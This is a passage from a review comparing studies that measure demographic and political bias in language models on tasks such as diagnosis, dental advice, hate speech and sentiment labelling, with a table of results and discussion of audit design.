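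*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested the separate effect of assigning a political side to the model itself. Two models became more sensitive to hate speech against their assigned side.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Task | Material | Models | Main result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relins and colleagues | Vulnerability | 100 police reports in 15 versions | Llama 8B and 70B, GPT-4o | At most 5.4 points | "Unknown" race or sex |
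| *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* | Diagnosis | 1,152 case descriptions | 10, up to Claude Sonnet 4 | Ambiguous cases: depression in 25% of White and 62% of Black patients | Other groups; clear cases |
| Wang and colleagues | Which child is at higher risk | 72 comparison prompts | 7, including GPT-5.3 Instant | Low-income child chosen in 40 of 42 decisions | The other child in the prompt |
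| Saravi and colleagues | Dental recommendations | 705 X-rays in 12 conditions | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Under 6% of a category | "Not stated"; missing fields |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Toxicity | 1,000 sentences, 56 phrases | Perspective API | +0.007 or +0.057, depending on the phrase | Original pronoun |
| Wang and Song | Hate speech | 421 templates, 7 groups | 4 from 2026 | Hate against women missed up to 8.3 points more often | Same template, other groups |
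| Elbouanani and colleagues | Sentiment | 450 sentences, 1,319 names | 7, up to GPT-4o mini | More negative for the right and far right | Invented names |
| Dubreuil and colleagues | Stance | Real posts, unedited | 5, including GPT-3.5 | Little effect of dialect | Posts in the other dialect |

None of these studies used a paraphrase of matched size as a control. In the triage questions, that control made most of the effects disappear. The closest substitutes are the missing fields in the dental study and the invented names in the political study.

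### Clear and ambiguous cases

The eating disorder study is the only one of these that deliberately varied how clear the case was, and its results differed sharply between clear and unclear cases. This pattern is to be expected even if the study's exact numbers turn out to be wrong because, as with the loan and visa decisions, the same shift in log-odds changes a probability much less when the model is nearly certain than when it is undecided.

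An audit made up of clear cases will therefore find very little unequal treatment, whatever the model has learned about the groups. ChatGPT's labels for patients' social circumstances are also consistent with this, since they changed most in an especially difficult category.

Rewording also changes more answers when the case is ambiguous, so a high flip rate in ambiguous cases isn't enough to show bias. Ambiguity doesn't guarantee a large effect either, since the effects of race and sex were small in the police accounts even though many of them had only circumstantial evidence.

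### Differences between models

The choice of model can affect a patient's diagnosis and recommended treatment far more than the patient's stated race does. Without any demographic information, Gemini diagnosed impacted teeth on 85% of the X-rays and Claude on 3%. Gemini mostly recommended extraction, while Claude recommended treating the root in 97% of cases.

That doesn't necessarily mean one model is less fair, since a model that recommended extraction for every patient would give bad advice but treat all groups alike. The gap between groups is more useful for comparing fairness, and it varies a lot from model to model. Changing only the group in a hateful template changed at least one label in 10.5% of the templates for Tencent's Hy4 Preview, but in 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In the eating disorder study, the odds ratio for depression between Black and White patients ranged from 2.7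 to 11.7.

The direction of a difference between groups is sometimes more consistent across models than its size. All ten models in that study diagnosed depression more often overall in Black patients than in White patients. For gender, the direction varied by model. Two of the older models diagnosed anorexia more often in women, while most of the others diagnosed it more often in men.

### Older and newer models

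The evidence is mixed on whether newer models show smaller effects. The small shifts in the dental study are encouraging, and GPT-4o was the least affected model in the police study. But Elbouanani and colleagues found stronger political bias in the larger versions of Llama and Qwen than in the smaller ones. In the eating disorder study, the more advanced Mistral model had the highest odds ratio for Black patients, and the basic Llama model had the lowest.

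Larger or more expensive models aren't necessarily newer. The clearest evidence about whether gaps have changed over time concerns women in hate speech detection. Researchers reported in 2021 that classifiers missed abuse of women more often than abuse of other groups, and two of the four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 still had a marked gap of this kind.

Comparing the dental result with older studies shows little, because the task, the scale and the way of stating identity all differ. No one yet runs a fixed set of edited texts on each new generation of models. The eating disorder researchers propose this kind of repeated audit, but they left out GPT-5, which was already available, and the version of Claude they had tested was withdrawn before they could repeat a check on it.

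### No stable ranking of attributes

Which attributes matter most depends on the task. Income produced the most consistent choices in the obesity study, but in the eating disorder study its effect was much smaller than that of race. Gender barely affected the results for police reports, but it had a larger effect than disability or religion on missed hate speech. For politicians, political alignment had a much larger effect than gender.

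The disadvantaged gender can differ between tasks. Models were more likely to miss hate against women, and they were less likely to answer "professor" when the person in a biography was changed to a woman. But among the invented names in the political study, women's names received slightly more positive labels than men's.

These results also use different units, so a 5-point change in a probability, an odds ratio of 6 and 0.055 of a category can't be ranked against each other. Comparing the gap between "deaf" and "tall" with the gap between "Muslim" and "Christian" also doesn't show whether a model is more biased about disability or religion, because only the first pair includes a neutral description.

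A proper ranking would require inserting every attribute into the same texts, with several phrases for each group and, as a control, a paraphrase of the same size as each edit. The short-story experiment came closest to this design but lacked the paraphrase control.
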